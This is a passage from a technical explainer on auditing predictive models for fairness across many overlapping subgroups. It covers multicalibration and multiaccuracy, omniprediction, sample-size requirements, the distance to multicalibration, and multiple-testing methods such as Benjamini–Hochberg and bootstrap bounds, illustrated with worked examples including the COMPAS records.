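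The same argument shows that correcting a score need not make it less accurate. An auditor can start from an existing model instead of from 0.5, and every exact correction moves its scores closer to the true probabilities. In contrast, training for equal decision rates penalizes unfairness in a way that may push a model away from its most accurate predictions. The formal guarantee is looser because it allows for approximation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated score has a mean squared distance from the true probabilities less than 6α above that of the best model in any chosen collection. With α = 0.01, that allowance is 0.06, which is large given that scoring everyone 0.5 produces a mean squared distance of at most 0.25.

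Kim and colleagues adapted the idea for a client who can query a commercial model but cannot retrain it. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs a modest set of labelled examples. It trains a simple learner, such as a small decision tree, to predict the model's errors, and adjusts the scores wherever the learner succeeds. It searches for errors across everyone, and also separately among people the model originally rated above 0.5 and those it rated below, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes. Searching separately also limits the harm to groups for which the model was already accurate.

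A model can get a group's average score right and still misclassify its members. Kim and colleagues show that the classification error in a subgroup is at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where γ is the subgroup's mass and τ measures how closely some function in the family matches the subgroup's true labels. If α and τ are both 0.01 and the subgroup is a tenth of the population, the bound is 40%, which is a weak guarantee.

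### Finding the next correction

Step 2 takes nearly all the computation, because each correction is simple arithmetic. It is the subgroup search from the previous section with a different target. The second model is trained on everyone in one score band to predict the difference between outcome and score from their attributes, rather than to predict decisions. If the scores in that band are wrong for some subgroup in the family, membership of that subgroup predicts the difference; otherwise, nothing in the family does.

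Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any efficient weak agnostic learner for a family of subgroups yields an efficient algorithm for multicalibration. The algorithm works even if the learner returns a rule that doesn't correspond to any subgroup in the family. As long as the rule is correlated with the errors, shifting scores slightly in the direction it indicates reduces the squared distance.

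Conversely, a multicalibrated score provably yields a weak agnostic learner. The learner predicts positive if the score exceeds 0.5, apart from some easy cases that a constant prediction handles. A fast algorithm for multicalibration would therefore also make weak agnostic learning fast, and researchers believe that problem is hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of multicalibration must grow at least as a fixed power of the number of subgroups, and that number is itself exponential in the number of attributes.

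It is less clear whether multiaccuracy is equally hard. The converse proof rounds the score at 0.5, and the example with groups A and B shows that rounding a score that is only multiaccurate can produce nothing useful. Casacuberta and colleagues take their result as evidence that multiaccuracy may be weaker than weak agnostic learning. Ordinary regression often achieves multiaccuracy. A logistic regression that includes a yes/no variable for every subgroup matches the mean outcome in each one on the data used to fit it. But nobody can include billions of variables, so a large family of subgroups still requires the search.

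Multicalibration can also require many more searches. Gopalan and colleagues compare the best upper bounds known in 2022 for a learner that reliably finds rules with correlation σ. The bounds are on the order of 1/σ² searches for multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy, and 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration. With α and σ both 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is a hundred searches against a million. Multicalibration also needs more data than plain calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of examples grows as 1/ε³ in the target error ε, instead of 1/ε².

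A learner that misses violating groups in a parity audit can miss them here too. This happens if the decisions of the classifier that accepts only black men and white women are used as scores of 1 and 0, and coin tosses decide the outcomes. A regression without an interaction term again finds no violating group, so the algorithm stops immediately. In this case, checking overall calibration would have exposed the problem, because only half of the people who scored 1 turn out positive.

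### What the guarantees leave out

Multicalibration usually prevents subgroups from having equal mean scores, and it does not make decisions equally frequent across them. If 10% of one subgroup and 30% of another will have a positive outcome, then with tolerance α the first subgroup's mean score can be at most 0.10 + α and the second's must be at least 0.30 − α. The means therefore differ by at least 0.20 − 2α, which is 0.16 when α = 0.02. A model that gave both subgroups the same mean score would be wrong about at least one of them by ten percentage points or more.

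Error rates differ as well. Suppose each subgroup has 1,000 members, and everyone scores either 0.05 or 0.55. In both subgroups, each score exactly equals the outcome rate among the members who receive it. The model flags everyone who scores 0.55.

| | Subgroup with a 10% rate | Subgroup with a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.55 | 100 people, 55 positive | 500 people, 275 positive |
| Score 0.05 | 900 people, 45 positive | 500 people, 25 positive |
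| Share flagged | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 45% | 8% |

If being flagged means a fraud investigation, an honest member of the second subgroup is about six times as likely to face one as an honest member of the first. The score is perfectly calibrated in both subgroups, so the correction algorithm would change nothing. Multicalibration does limit a model's overconfidence. Gopalan and colleagues prove that degree-two multicalibration is enough to ensure that the mean score of a subgroup's true positives is no higher than it would be if the model knew every true probability, but this bound doesn't compare one subgroup with another.

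The guarantee also covers only the groups in the family. Suppose a population consists of 100 women over 60, 100 younger women and 100 men over 60, all of whom score 0.5. Every woman over 60 is positive, and nobody else is. Then 100 of the 200 women are positive, and so are 100 of the 200 people over 60. If the family contains only "women" and "people over 60", the score is multicalibrated, even though it gives every woman over 60 half the probability she should have. It isn't even calibrated overall, since only a third of the population is positive. Derhake, Devic and colleagues note in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that this can happen even when the subgroups cover everyone, and that multicalibration places no requirement on people whom no subgroup covers. Fairness gerrymandering is therefore possible with calibration, just as it is with decision rates,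 and the remedy is again to include combinations such as "women over 60" in the family.

A more serious limit is that a multicalibrated score reproduces whatever bias the recorded outcomes contain, and a richer family of subgroups makes it do so in finer detail. Suppose 30% of each of two subgroups commit some offence within a year, but the police record only a third of the offences in one of them. The recorded rates are then 10% and 30%. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.3 would be right about both subgroups, but the correction algorithm would lower the under-recorded subgroup's scores to 0.1. The same problem would arise with a chatbot if the people who label its refusals as justified or unjustified were biased.

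Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data. They add that accurate records may still contain too little information. A lender that has rarely lent to a community has few examples from which to learn who in that community repays. If the only recorded attribute is membership of the community, the best any method can do is predict the community's average repayment rate for every member, and this satisfies multicalibration.

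### The case for calibrated scores

Defenders reply that equal rates can be the wrong goal. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering Ashkenazi customers' scores to match everyone else's would hide a real risk from them. The company also shouldn't give all Ashkenazi customers the same high score. If the family of groups is rich enough, multicalibration requires the company to find out who is at risk within each population, even if more Ashkenazi customers then get false alarms.

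The example is persuasive because a higher score helps the person who receives it, and because nobody suspects that the disease rates reflect past injustice. Neither is true of loans or policing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be right where, for instance, historical discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. They suggest that a decision-maker could adjust a multicalibrated score to correct for this. On this view, the score should estimate the risk as accurately as the data allow, and the decision-maker should then choose how to act on it.

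*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason for separating prediction from decision. A loss function measures how bad each action is under each outcome. Developers normally train a model for one loss function, but the same prediction may serve several decisions. A person's probability of having an infectious disease matters both for taking a walk outside and for working a shift in a nursing home, but the harm from a mistake is very different. An omnipredictor is a single score that supports good decisions for a collection of loss functions, including ones nobody had thought of during training.

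More exactly, for each loss function in the collection, there must be a way to choose actions from the scores alone whose loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in a chosen class. For example, if missing a positive case has a loss of 2 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, it is best to act whenever the probability of a positive case exceeds 1/3. If these losses change, only the threshold has to change, and the model doesn't need retraining.

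Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated score is an omnipredictor for all loss functions that are convex and don't change too abruptly. Convex means that the loss from a compromise between two actions is never more than the average of their losses. The proof starts with all the people who have the same score, say 0.3, and any competing rule from the class. It then simplifies the rule in three steps.

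1. Replace the rule's actions by two averages, one for the people who turn out positive and one for the people who turn out negative. By convexity, this can't raise the cost.
2. Replace the two averages by a single action. Among people with the same score, multicalibration leaves almost no correlation between the rule and the outcome, so the two averages were nearly equal and the cost barely changes.
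3. Compare that single action with the best action for a group in which 30% are positive. The score already recommends the best one, so the competing rule cannot do noticeably better.

In the subgroup of 200, a decision-maker who faces the costs above and trusts the original scores acts only on people scored 0.8. This misses 40 positive cases, which cost 80, and causes 40 false alarms, which cost 40, for a total of 120. Acting on everyone in the subgroup would have cost 100. After the correction to 0.4 and 0.6, both scores exceed the threshold of 1/3, so the decision-maker acts on everyone.

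Across the whole population, the original scores still lead to a total loss of 120, because they cause no mistakes about anyone outside the subgroup. Acting on everyone would lead to a loss of 200, and acting on nobody 400. This fits a result by Gopalan and colleagues, who prove that for yes/no rules, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for good decisions in the whole population under any bounded loss function. But people in the subgroup still get worse decisions than a simple rule would give them. Multicalibration can extend the guarantee to each subgroup if the family also contains the combinations of subgroups and competing rules. The loss function may differ between subgroups, for instance when a treatment carries more risk for older patients.

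Gopalan and colleagues also show that when rules can recommend many different actions, multicalibration no longer ensures good decisions under every non-convex loss function. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes later efforts to cover more loss functions with fewer resources than multicalibration requires.

For fairness, the more important restriction is that these loss functions add up losses person by person. Equal approval rates depend on all the decisions together, so no such loss function can express them. A lender who wants equal rates has to impose them separately when turning scores into decisions. Omniprediction also measures success by the decision-maker's own loss function. If a lender's loss function assigns no loss to rejecting a reliable borrower, using a multicalibrated score to minimize that loss can still mean rejecting reliable borrowers.

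## How much data an audit needs

An auditor can only estimate a subgroup's true acceptance rate and true rate of positive outcomes from a sample, and how large that sample must be depends on the task. Checking a fixed model against a tolerance requires data on few people, even with billions of subgroups, as long as the audit gives small subgroups little weight. Building a multicalibrated predictor requires more data. Measuring how far a predictor's scores are from perfect multicalibration can be impossible with any finite amount of data.

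### Checking a fixed model

Start with a single average, such as the share of a population that a model accepts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a sample average strays far from the true one. If each of n randomly drawn people contributes a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

An auditor who wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence sets this expression to 0.05 and solves for n. The answer is ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 people.

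Now suppose the auditor wants M averages to be accurate at the same time, all from one sample. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is M times the expression above. This holds however much the subgroups overlap. If δ is the chance of failure the auditor will accept, the sample size is

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of averages. Twenty yes/no attributes define 3²⁰ groups, or about 3.5 billion. The formula gives about 5,130 people for all of them, seven times as many as for a single average. For forty attributes, it gives about 9,530. This is why Kearns and colleagues regard the number of subgroups as a problem for computation, not for estimation.

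Statisticians call this property uniform convergence, which means that every sample average in the family is simultaneously close to its true value. It allows an auditor to search a sample for the worst subgroup and still trust the estimate for that subgroup to within ε. A guarantee for one average at a time would not be enough, because the search picks the most extreme of billions of estimates.

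The formula doesn't work for infinite families of groups, such as all age ranges when age can be any number. For these, learning theorists replace the logarithm with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people that the family can split in every possible way. If two people are aged 30 and 50, some age range contains both, another contains neither, and others contain only the younger or only the older. But for any three people, no age range contains the youngest and the oldest without the middle one, so the VC dimension of this family is 2.

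The sample an audit needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the family of groups divided by ε². For a finite family, the VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. Linear threshold groups on 18 attributes, which Kearns and colleagues searched in their experiments, have a VC dimension of 19. The family of all possible sets of people can split any sample in any way, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample is large enough.

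### Small subgroups

A sample of 5,130 people guarantees little about small subgroups, because each of those averages runs over the whole population. In an audit of statistical parity, each member of a subgroup contributes the model's decision, 1 or 0, minus the overall acceptance rate, and everyone else contributes 0. The average is therefore the subgroup's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. An auditor with 5,130 people knows each of these products to within 0.05, apart from a small error in the overall rate. But the product for a subgroup with 2% of the population can't exceed 0.02, so the auditor learns nothing new about that subgroup.

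A threshold of γ = 0.01 requires more precision. By the same formula, the auditor needs about 513,000 people to estimate every product to within 0.005. Adding attributes requires little extra data, but making the estimates ten times as precise requires a hundred times as much.

An auditor needs data on about 385 of a subgroup's members to estimate its acceptance rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, using the normal approximation (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²). If the subgroup makes up 0.1% of the population, finding 385 members takes about 385,000 randomly chosen users. For this precision on every sufficiently large subgroup at once, the auditor needs about 5,130 members of each, by Hoeffding's inequality.

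| Subgroup's share of the population | Random users needed for one such subgroup | Random users needed for all subgroups at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 | 51,300 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 513,000 |
| 0.1% | 385,000 | 5.1 million |
| 0.01% | 3.9 million | 51 million |

The last column assumes twenty yes/no attributes. Within a column, halving a subgroup's share doubles the figure, whichever family of groups is chosen. Auditors can reduce the figures by recruiting members of a subgroup directly, by using estimators that pool information across related groups or, when auditing a chatbot, by inventing users with the attributes they want to test.

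### Checking calibration at every score

Multicalibration requires accuracy at each score, so checking it takes more data than checking one rate per subgroup. Recent work mostly uses a measure based on expected calibration error. For each score, the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and received that score is multiplied by the gap between the score and those people's outcome rate. The sum over all scores is the subgroup's error, and the largest subgroup error is the predictor's multicalibration error.

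In the earlier example of 200 people in a population of 400, the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 were each off by 20 percentage points for a quarter of the population, so the error is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. This measure also weights each subgroup by its share of the population, so a subgroup with 0.1% of the population can contribute at most 0.001.

The error is a sum of absolute gaps, so to estimate it reliably, the auditor has to control one average for every way of assigning a plus or a minus to the scores. With m different scores, there are 2ᵐ averages per subgroup. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of averages, which adds a term proportional to m. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that on the order of (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate a given predictor's error to within ε, where d is the VC dimension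 of the family. At least √d/ε² are necessary, so the exact requirement is still unknown. For twenty scores and the 3²⁰ groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 31,000 people to estimate the error to within 0.05. Computing the error from those records may still be intractable.

These figures apply to a model that was fixed before the auditor drew the sample. If a developer uses the same sample to choose among many candidate models, the estimates have to be accurate for all the candidates as well as all the subgroups. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, by Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, studies this case. For a finite set of candidates, the required sample size again grows only with the logarithm of their number. But *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that accurate estimates don't ensure that any of the candidates is good. The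 developer could learn from them that every candidate is badly miscalibrated.

### Building a multicalibrated predictor

Building a multicalibrated predictor takes more data than estimating the average outcome in each subgroup, because the developer has to find good scores. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for error ε, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of subgroups can grow as a fixed power of 1/ε. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for plain calibration.

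A simple calculation shows where the cube comes from. If a predictor uses K evenly spaced scores, rounding each person's score to the nearest one adds an error of up to about 1/K, so K has to be about 1/ε. If n examples are spread evenly over the scores, each score has n/K examples, and the estimate of its outcome rate is off by about √(K/n). Keeping that error below ε takes K/ε² examples, which is 1/ε³. A developer who needs only plain calibration can give everyone the same score, so K is 1 and 1/ε² examples are enough.

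The 1/ε³ growth can also be avoided if the number of groups is small and fixed. Ten overlapping groups divide a population into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and the predictor can give each person the average outcome of their cell. The data needed then grows as 1/ε², multiplied by up to 1,024. Ignoring constants, this approach needs less data than the general method only when 2ᵏ is below 1/ε, where k is the number of groups. At an error of ε = 0.01, the limit is six groups.

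To prove that no method can do better in general, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population in which any multicalibrated predictor must also be accurate. The population has m equally common types of people, with m close to 1/ε. The true probability of a positive outcome rises from each type to the next, and each type's probability is shifted slightly according to one bit of a secret code word.

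1. Multicalibration forces accuracy. Since the true probabilities rise, any given score is too high for the types below some point on the staircase and too low for those above it. In the whole population, these errors can cancel. The family contains groups whose combinations approximate a cut at any point, so the errors on the two sides of the cut have to be small separately. The average prediction error is then at most about log m times the multicalibration error.
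2. Accuracy reveals the code word. Any two code words in the collection differ in a constant fraction of their bits, so their staircases differ by an amount of order 1/m on average. If a predictor's average error is well below that, only one staircase is close to it, and anyone holding the predictor can read off the code word.
3. Finding the code word takes many examples. The number of code words is exponential in m, so identifying the right one takes on the order of m bits of information. The staircases differ by only about 1/m at each type, so one person's yes/no outcome supplies only about 1/m² bits. Dividing m by 1/m² gives m³ examples, which is about 1/ε³.

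The number of groups in the construction grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so the difficulty comes almost entirely from how the groups divide the population rather than from how many there are. But the construction is a worst case, and a population with only a few distinct risk levels could need far less data.

Earlier methods needed many more examples. Converted to the same measure of error, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues takes about 1/ε⁷. At an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is ten million examples, compared with a thousand for 1/ε³. In 2022, methods based on online prediction, in which an algorithm scores people one at a time and learns each outcome before the next, lowered the figure to 1/ε⁴. A method published in 2025 reaches 1/ε³ after a similar conversion. Two other algorithms convert to 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰, but these figures make both look worse than they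 are. The second, for example, was designed for a squared measure of error, for which it needs only 1/ε⁵.

### Fixed scores and efficient searches

The online methods produce a long series of scoring rules, and the final predictor picks one at random each time it scores someone. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that this randomness can give two identical people different scores and also complicates auditing. The best earlier method that gives each person a fixed score needed about 1/ε⁶ examples.

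Drawing a randomized predictor's scores once and keeping them can ruin its calibration. Suppose half of all borrowers are of a type that never repays, and the other half are of a type that always does. A predictor gives each non-payer a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise a score of 2/3. For payers it reverses the probabilities. A third of the people who score 1/3 repay, as do two-thirds of those who score 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if a single draw sets the score for everyone of a type, the calibration error is at least 1/6 whatever the outcome.

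The difficulty disappears when every type is rare, because the luck of thousands of separate coin flips averages out. It also disappears when a type is so common that the developer can estimate its outcome rate directly. Many types fall between these extremes. Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each type's outcome rate, narrower for types that appear more often in the data, and allow only random scores near that interval. Fixing the coin flips then does little damage. The resulting predictor needs about

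(1/ε + log M)/ε²

examples for M subgroups, up to logarithmic factors, so fixed scores reach the same 1/ε³. With the 3²⁰ groups, log M is about 22. At an error of 0.05, 1/ε is 20, so 3.5 billion subgroups add about as much to the sample as the need for many scores does. At an error of 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and the subgroups matter much less.

This rate assumes that the algorithm can go through the subgroups one by one. Practical methods instead use a learner to find the subgroup that best fits a set of weighted examples, as in the searches described earlier. Okoroafor shows that this shortcut saves computation but can require data from more people. For a family of VC dimension d, a method that uses only such a learner can succeed with about d/ε³ examples. When d is at least about 1/ε, no such method that makes a reasonable number of calls to the learner can do better in the worst case. With d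 = 100 and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples, compared with 11,000 for a method that lists the subgroups. Earlier methods that relied on a learner needed even more examples, on the order of 1/ε⁷ or more.

### Weaker and stronger guarantees

Researchers proposed calibrated multiaccuracy, which does not require calibration within each subgroup, as a less demanding substitute for multicalibration. Until November 2026, nobody had shown that it needed less data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that it does. Unlike multicalibration, it needs less data when the predictor may choose scores at random, with about 1/ε^(5/2) examples required instead of the roughly 1/ε^(8/3) required when each person's score must be fixed.

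Random rounding reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose the allowed scores include 0.2 and 0.3, and someone's unrounded score is 0.23. The predictor gives that person 0.2 with 70% probability and 0.3 with 30% probability, so the average is still 0.23 and the subgroup averages don't change. Rounding introduces calibration errors at each allowed score, but if the scores are spaced carefully, most of the errors from neighbouring intervals cancel. With K scores, the remaining error is about 1/K² instead of 1/K, so the predictor needs fewer scores and has more examples for each.

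Predicting several quantities together takes much more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict how long each patient will stay, how variable the stay is, and whether there is a risk of a very long one. The variance can't always be multicalibrated by itself. Suppose half of the patients always stay one day and half always stay two. The variance is zero for each kind of patient, so zero is the right prediction for both. But the variance among everyone who receives that prediction is 1/4. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds of patient, so the variance within each group is zero, as predicted.

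The August 2026 result is that about 1/ε^(k+2) examples are necessary and sufficient for k such quantities, when k is at least 2 and each quantity makes sense only once the earlier ones are known. As with a single score, the number of examples has to be the number of grid cells divided by ε², and a grid with about 1/ε values for each quantity has about 1/εᵏ cells. Similarly, a predictor of the averages of d outcomes needs about 1/ε^(d+2) examples. For example, a predictor that gives the chance that a chatbot's answer is a refusal and the chance that it is condescending needs about 1/ε⁴ examples if it must be calibrated for each pair of predictions.

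| Guarantee | Growth with the error ε | At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, or plain calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration for two quantities together | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration for three quantities together | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |

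The table assumes that the number of subgroups grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε. The omitted constants and logarithms could change any of the entries considerably, so they are useful for comparing guarantees but not for planning a study.

### Measuring the distance to multicalibration

A small multicalibration error means that no subgroup's scores are far from its outcomes, but it doesn't measure how far the predictor is from perfect multicalibration. Derhake and colleagues study this distance to multicalibration, which is the smallest average change in people's scores that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated on every subgroup. They show that on some populations, no finite sample is enough to determine whether the distance is zero or more than 0.3.

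Their example uses only three equally common types of people and two groups. The labels below were added for illustration. α is a small number that the auditor doesn't know.

| Type | Groups | True probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | Women | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Women over 60 | Women; people over 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Men over 60 | People over 60 | 0.8 + α | 0.5 |

If α is zero, half of the women and half of the over-60s are positive. The score of 0.5 is then perfectly multicalibrated on the two groups, so the distance is zero.

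If α is 0.001, the rate among the over-60s is 0.5005. Raising their scores to 0.5005 corrects the error for that group but creates one for women. Women over 60 now have a different score from younger women, so each score must match the rate among the women who receive it, and 0.5 is far from the younger women's true probability of 0.8. Raising everyone's score to 0.5005 also fails, because the rate among women is still 0.5. Satisfying both groups exactly requires giving each type its true probability, which changes every score by at least 0.3.

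The distance therefore jumps from zero to more than 0.3 when α rises above zero. An auditor whose sample includes 640,000 men over 60 can estimate their rate to within about 0.001, but α could be 0.0001. For any sample size, some positive α would be too small to detect but would still put the distance above 0.3.

This impossibility doesn't affect audits that allow a tolerance. At α = 0.001, the score is off by 0.0005 for the over-60s and by nothing for women, so any reasonable audit would pass it whether α is zero or not. But the example does show that a small error is not evidence that a perfect predictor is nearby. In another example by Derhake and colleagues, even halving an already small error requires a large change in the scores. The distance to calibrated multiaccuracy can jump in the same way, but the distance to plain calibration never changes by more than the average change in the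 true probabilities.

Derhake and colleagues propose two replacements. The first smooths out the jump by taking the largest distance among all populations whose true probabilities are within a small margin of the real ones, then shrinking that margin to zero. In the example, it gives 0.3 at α = 0 instead of zero. The second adds every intersection of groups to the family before measuring the distance. Women over 60 then count as a group of their own, so their score has to be 0.2. The other two types must then receive their true probabilities too, and the distance is again 0.3.

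The two measures are equal whenever the groups cover the whole population. The score of 0.5 looked perfect at α = 0 only because its errors about women over 60 happened to cancel opposite errors in both groups, and the slightest change in the true probabilities ends the cancellation. An auditor who wants a stable measure of distance therefore has to include the intersections.

Both replacements can still require enormous samples, because k groups can divide a population into almost 2ᵏ cells. Derhake and colleagues describe a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5. In one possible population, every profile has a 50% chance of a positive outcome, and the new distance is zero. In another, half of the profiles always have a positive outcome and the rest never do, and the distance is 0.5. An auditor who has seen each profile at most once has almost no way to tell these populations apart, since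 the outcomes look like coin tosses in both. With twenty yes/no attributes, two people with the same profile turn up after about 1,300 random draws on average, so the problem is manageable. With sixty attributes, it takes more than a billion draws. Collecting several independent outcomes for the same case might help, such as by asking several doctors to read one X-ray.

Derhake and colleagues prove that an auditor can estimate the new distance from a manageable sample when there are few cells and none is tiny, but their guarantee is loose. The upper limit it gives is at least four times the square root of the product of the number of cells and the estimate. With eight cells and an estimate of 0.01, that limit is above 1, the largest value a distance between scores can have.

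## Statistical tests for many small, overlapping groups

Many auditors have only a file of recorded decisions and cannot collect more data, even when some groups in the file are tiny. The sample sizes in the previous section come mostly from worst-case formulas. A statistical test instead uses the recorded decisions to estimate how far the rates in the file could be from the true rates.

### One rate per group

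Auditors usually split the test data by group and compute one rate for each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly the groups become too small for this. Of the 5,000 diabetes patients in its test data, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Race, sex and age band define 32 groups, of which eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Auditors often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so the audit no longer covers the people most likely to be overlooked.

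Auditors who keep the small groups often compare every gap with one fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones, because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They replace the threshold with a significance test that uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones.

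A group can be too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model rejects 30% of everyone, a group of ten needs at least six rejections before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of everyone, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. Under equal treatment, everyone in a group of 35 would be rejected about 2.5% of the time.

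Statistical significance is a poor measure of harm. With a million people in each of two groups, even a gap of 0.2 points is significant. The number of tests is a larger problem. If an auditor tests 10,000 fairly treated groups at the 5% level, about 500 will look badly treated. If another 40 groups are badly treated and the tests detect them all, about 500 of the 540 detections are false. Ferrara and colleagues test each group at the same level without correcting for the number of tests.

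The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 groups is then tested at the 0.0005% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. In a group of 100 people with a rate near one half, the smallest significant gap rises from about 10 points to about 23.

### Certifying and flagging

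*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) distinguishes between certifying that a group's disparity is within some bound and flagging a group whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, for example one whose false positive rate is more than five points above average. A group with too few members may get neither a flag nor a useful certificate.

Certificates have a stronger guarantee than flags. With 95% confidence, the bounds for all groups in the family hold at the same time, so the auditor can look up any group, even one chosen after seeing the results. For flags, Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They argue that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate. That is reasonable if a flag leads to further investigation, but if each flag led to a fine, the developer could fairly demand the stronger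 guarantee.

To decide which groups to flag, the auditor computes a p-value for each of the m groups, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 10%/m. The auditor flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. With 48 groups, Bonferroni at the 10% level flags only groups with p-values below 0.0021, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags at least ten groups if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.0208.

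Cherian and Candès prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples even when groups overlap, provided each person's result is yes or no. The proof works because the p-values of overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together. It also assumes a finite list of groups, none of them vanishingly small, and a known target rate. For an infinite family of groups, they suggest searching half of the data for suspicious groups and testing only those groups on the other half.

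Overlap between groups makes a guarantee about the share of false flags less informative. Suppose one real disparity produces nine flags for nearly the same people, and a tenth flag elsewhere is due to chance. Only 10% of the flags are false, but they represent just two distinct findings, one of which is false.

### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

The bounds come from the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data already in hand. For a lower bound on every group's disparity, the procedure is:

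1. Compute each group's disparity in the file.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the file, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each group, subtract the original disparity from the disparity in the new sample. Multiply the difference by the group's share of the file and by its share of the new sample.
4. Keep only the largest of these numbers across all groups.
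5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and let t be the value that 95% of the largest deviations do not exceed.
6. For a group with share P of the file, the lower bound is its observed disparity minus t/P².

Upper bounds work the same way with the signs reversed.

The weights in step 3 keep the tiniest groups from determining t, much as group mass does in a parity audit. But dividing by P² makes the margins very wide for small groups. A group with 10% of the file gets a margin 100 times as wide as the whole population's, although its sampling error is only about three times as large. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the deviations so that, as groups shrink, margins grow no faster than sampling error for every group above a chosen size, such as 1% of the file. Below that size, margins still widen quickly, and a group with 0.1% of the file gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group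 with 1%.

The bootstrap improves on Bonferroni because it accounts for correlation between the groups' errors. Bonferroni adds up the separate chances of error, which makes the tests stricter than necessary when one unlucky sample distorts the rates for women, women over 60 and unmarried women over 60. If an auditor lists the same group 1,000 times, Bonferroni divides the significance threshold for each test by 1,000. The bootstrap's margin doesn't change, because the largest of 1,000 identical deviations is the same as any one of them. The bootstrap can also cover infinite families of groups, as long as their VC dimension is finite.

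Computation is a tighter limit. With 3²⁰ groups and 500 new samples, step 4 requires computing about 1.7 trillion disparities. Cherian and Candès offer a certificate that needs less computation but shows only whether a disparity is within a fixed tolerance. Its deviations are plain sums over people, so a fast search can find the largest one for simple families such as age ranges. For combinations of attributes, the search is the same kind that is hard in the worst case. If it misses the largest deviation, t comes out too small and the auditor may issue certificates that the data don't support.

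### How the bounds and flags performed

In one of Cherian and Candès's experiments, a model predicts a range of values for each case, and the range should contain the true value 90% of the time. The input is a number between 0 and 5, and the groups are the 1,275 intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1. From 4,000 cases, the method certified with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

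The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In simulations meant to give 90% confidence, all the rescaled bounds held simultaneously in 81% of trials with 200 cases and in 88% with 1,600. Even so, with 1,600 cases, rescaling let the auditor certify 74% of the groups that met a given standard, compared with 38% without it.

On census data from California, the share of false flags stayed well below the permitted 10% at every sample size. False flags are most likely for groups at the edge of the tolerance, and most groups that should not have been flagged were comfortably within it.

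Cherian and Candès also audited the COMPAS records of 6,781 defendants, using 48 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for false positive rates more than five points above average. Among African-American defendants, they flagged the younger groups, and they flagged nearly every group under 25 regardless of race.

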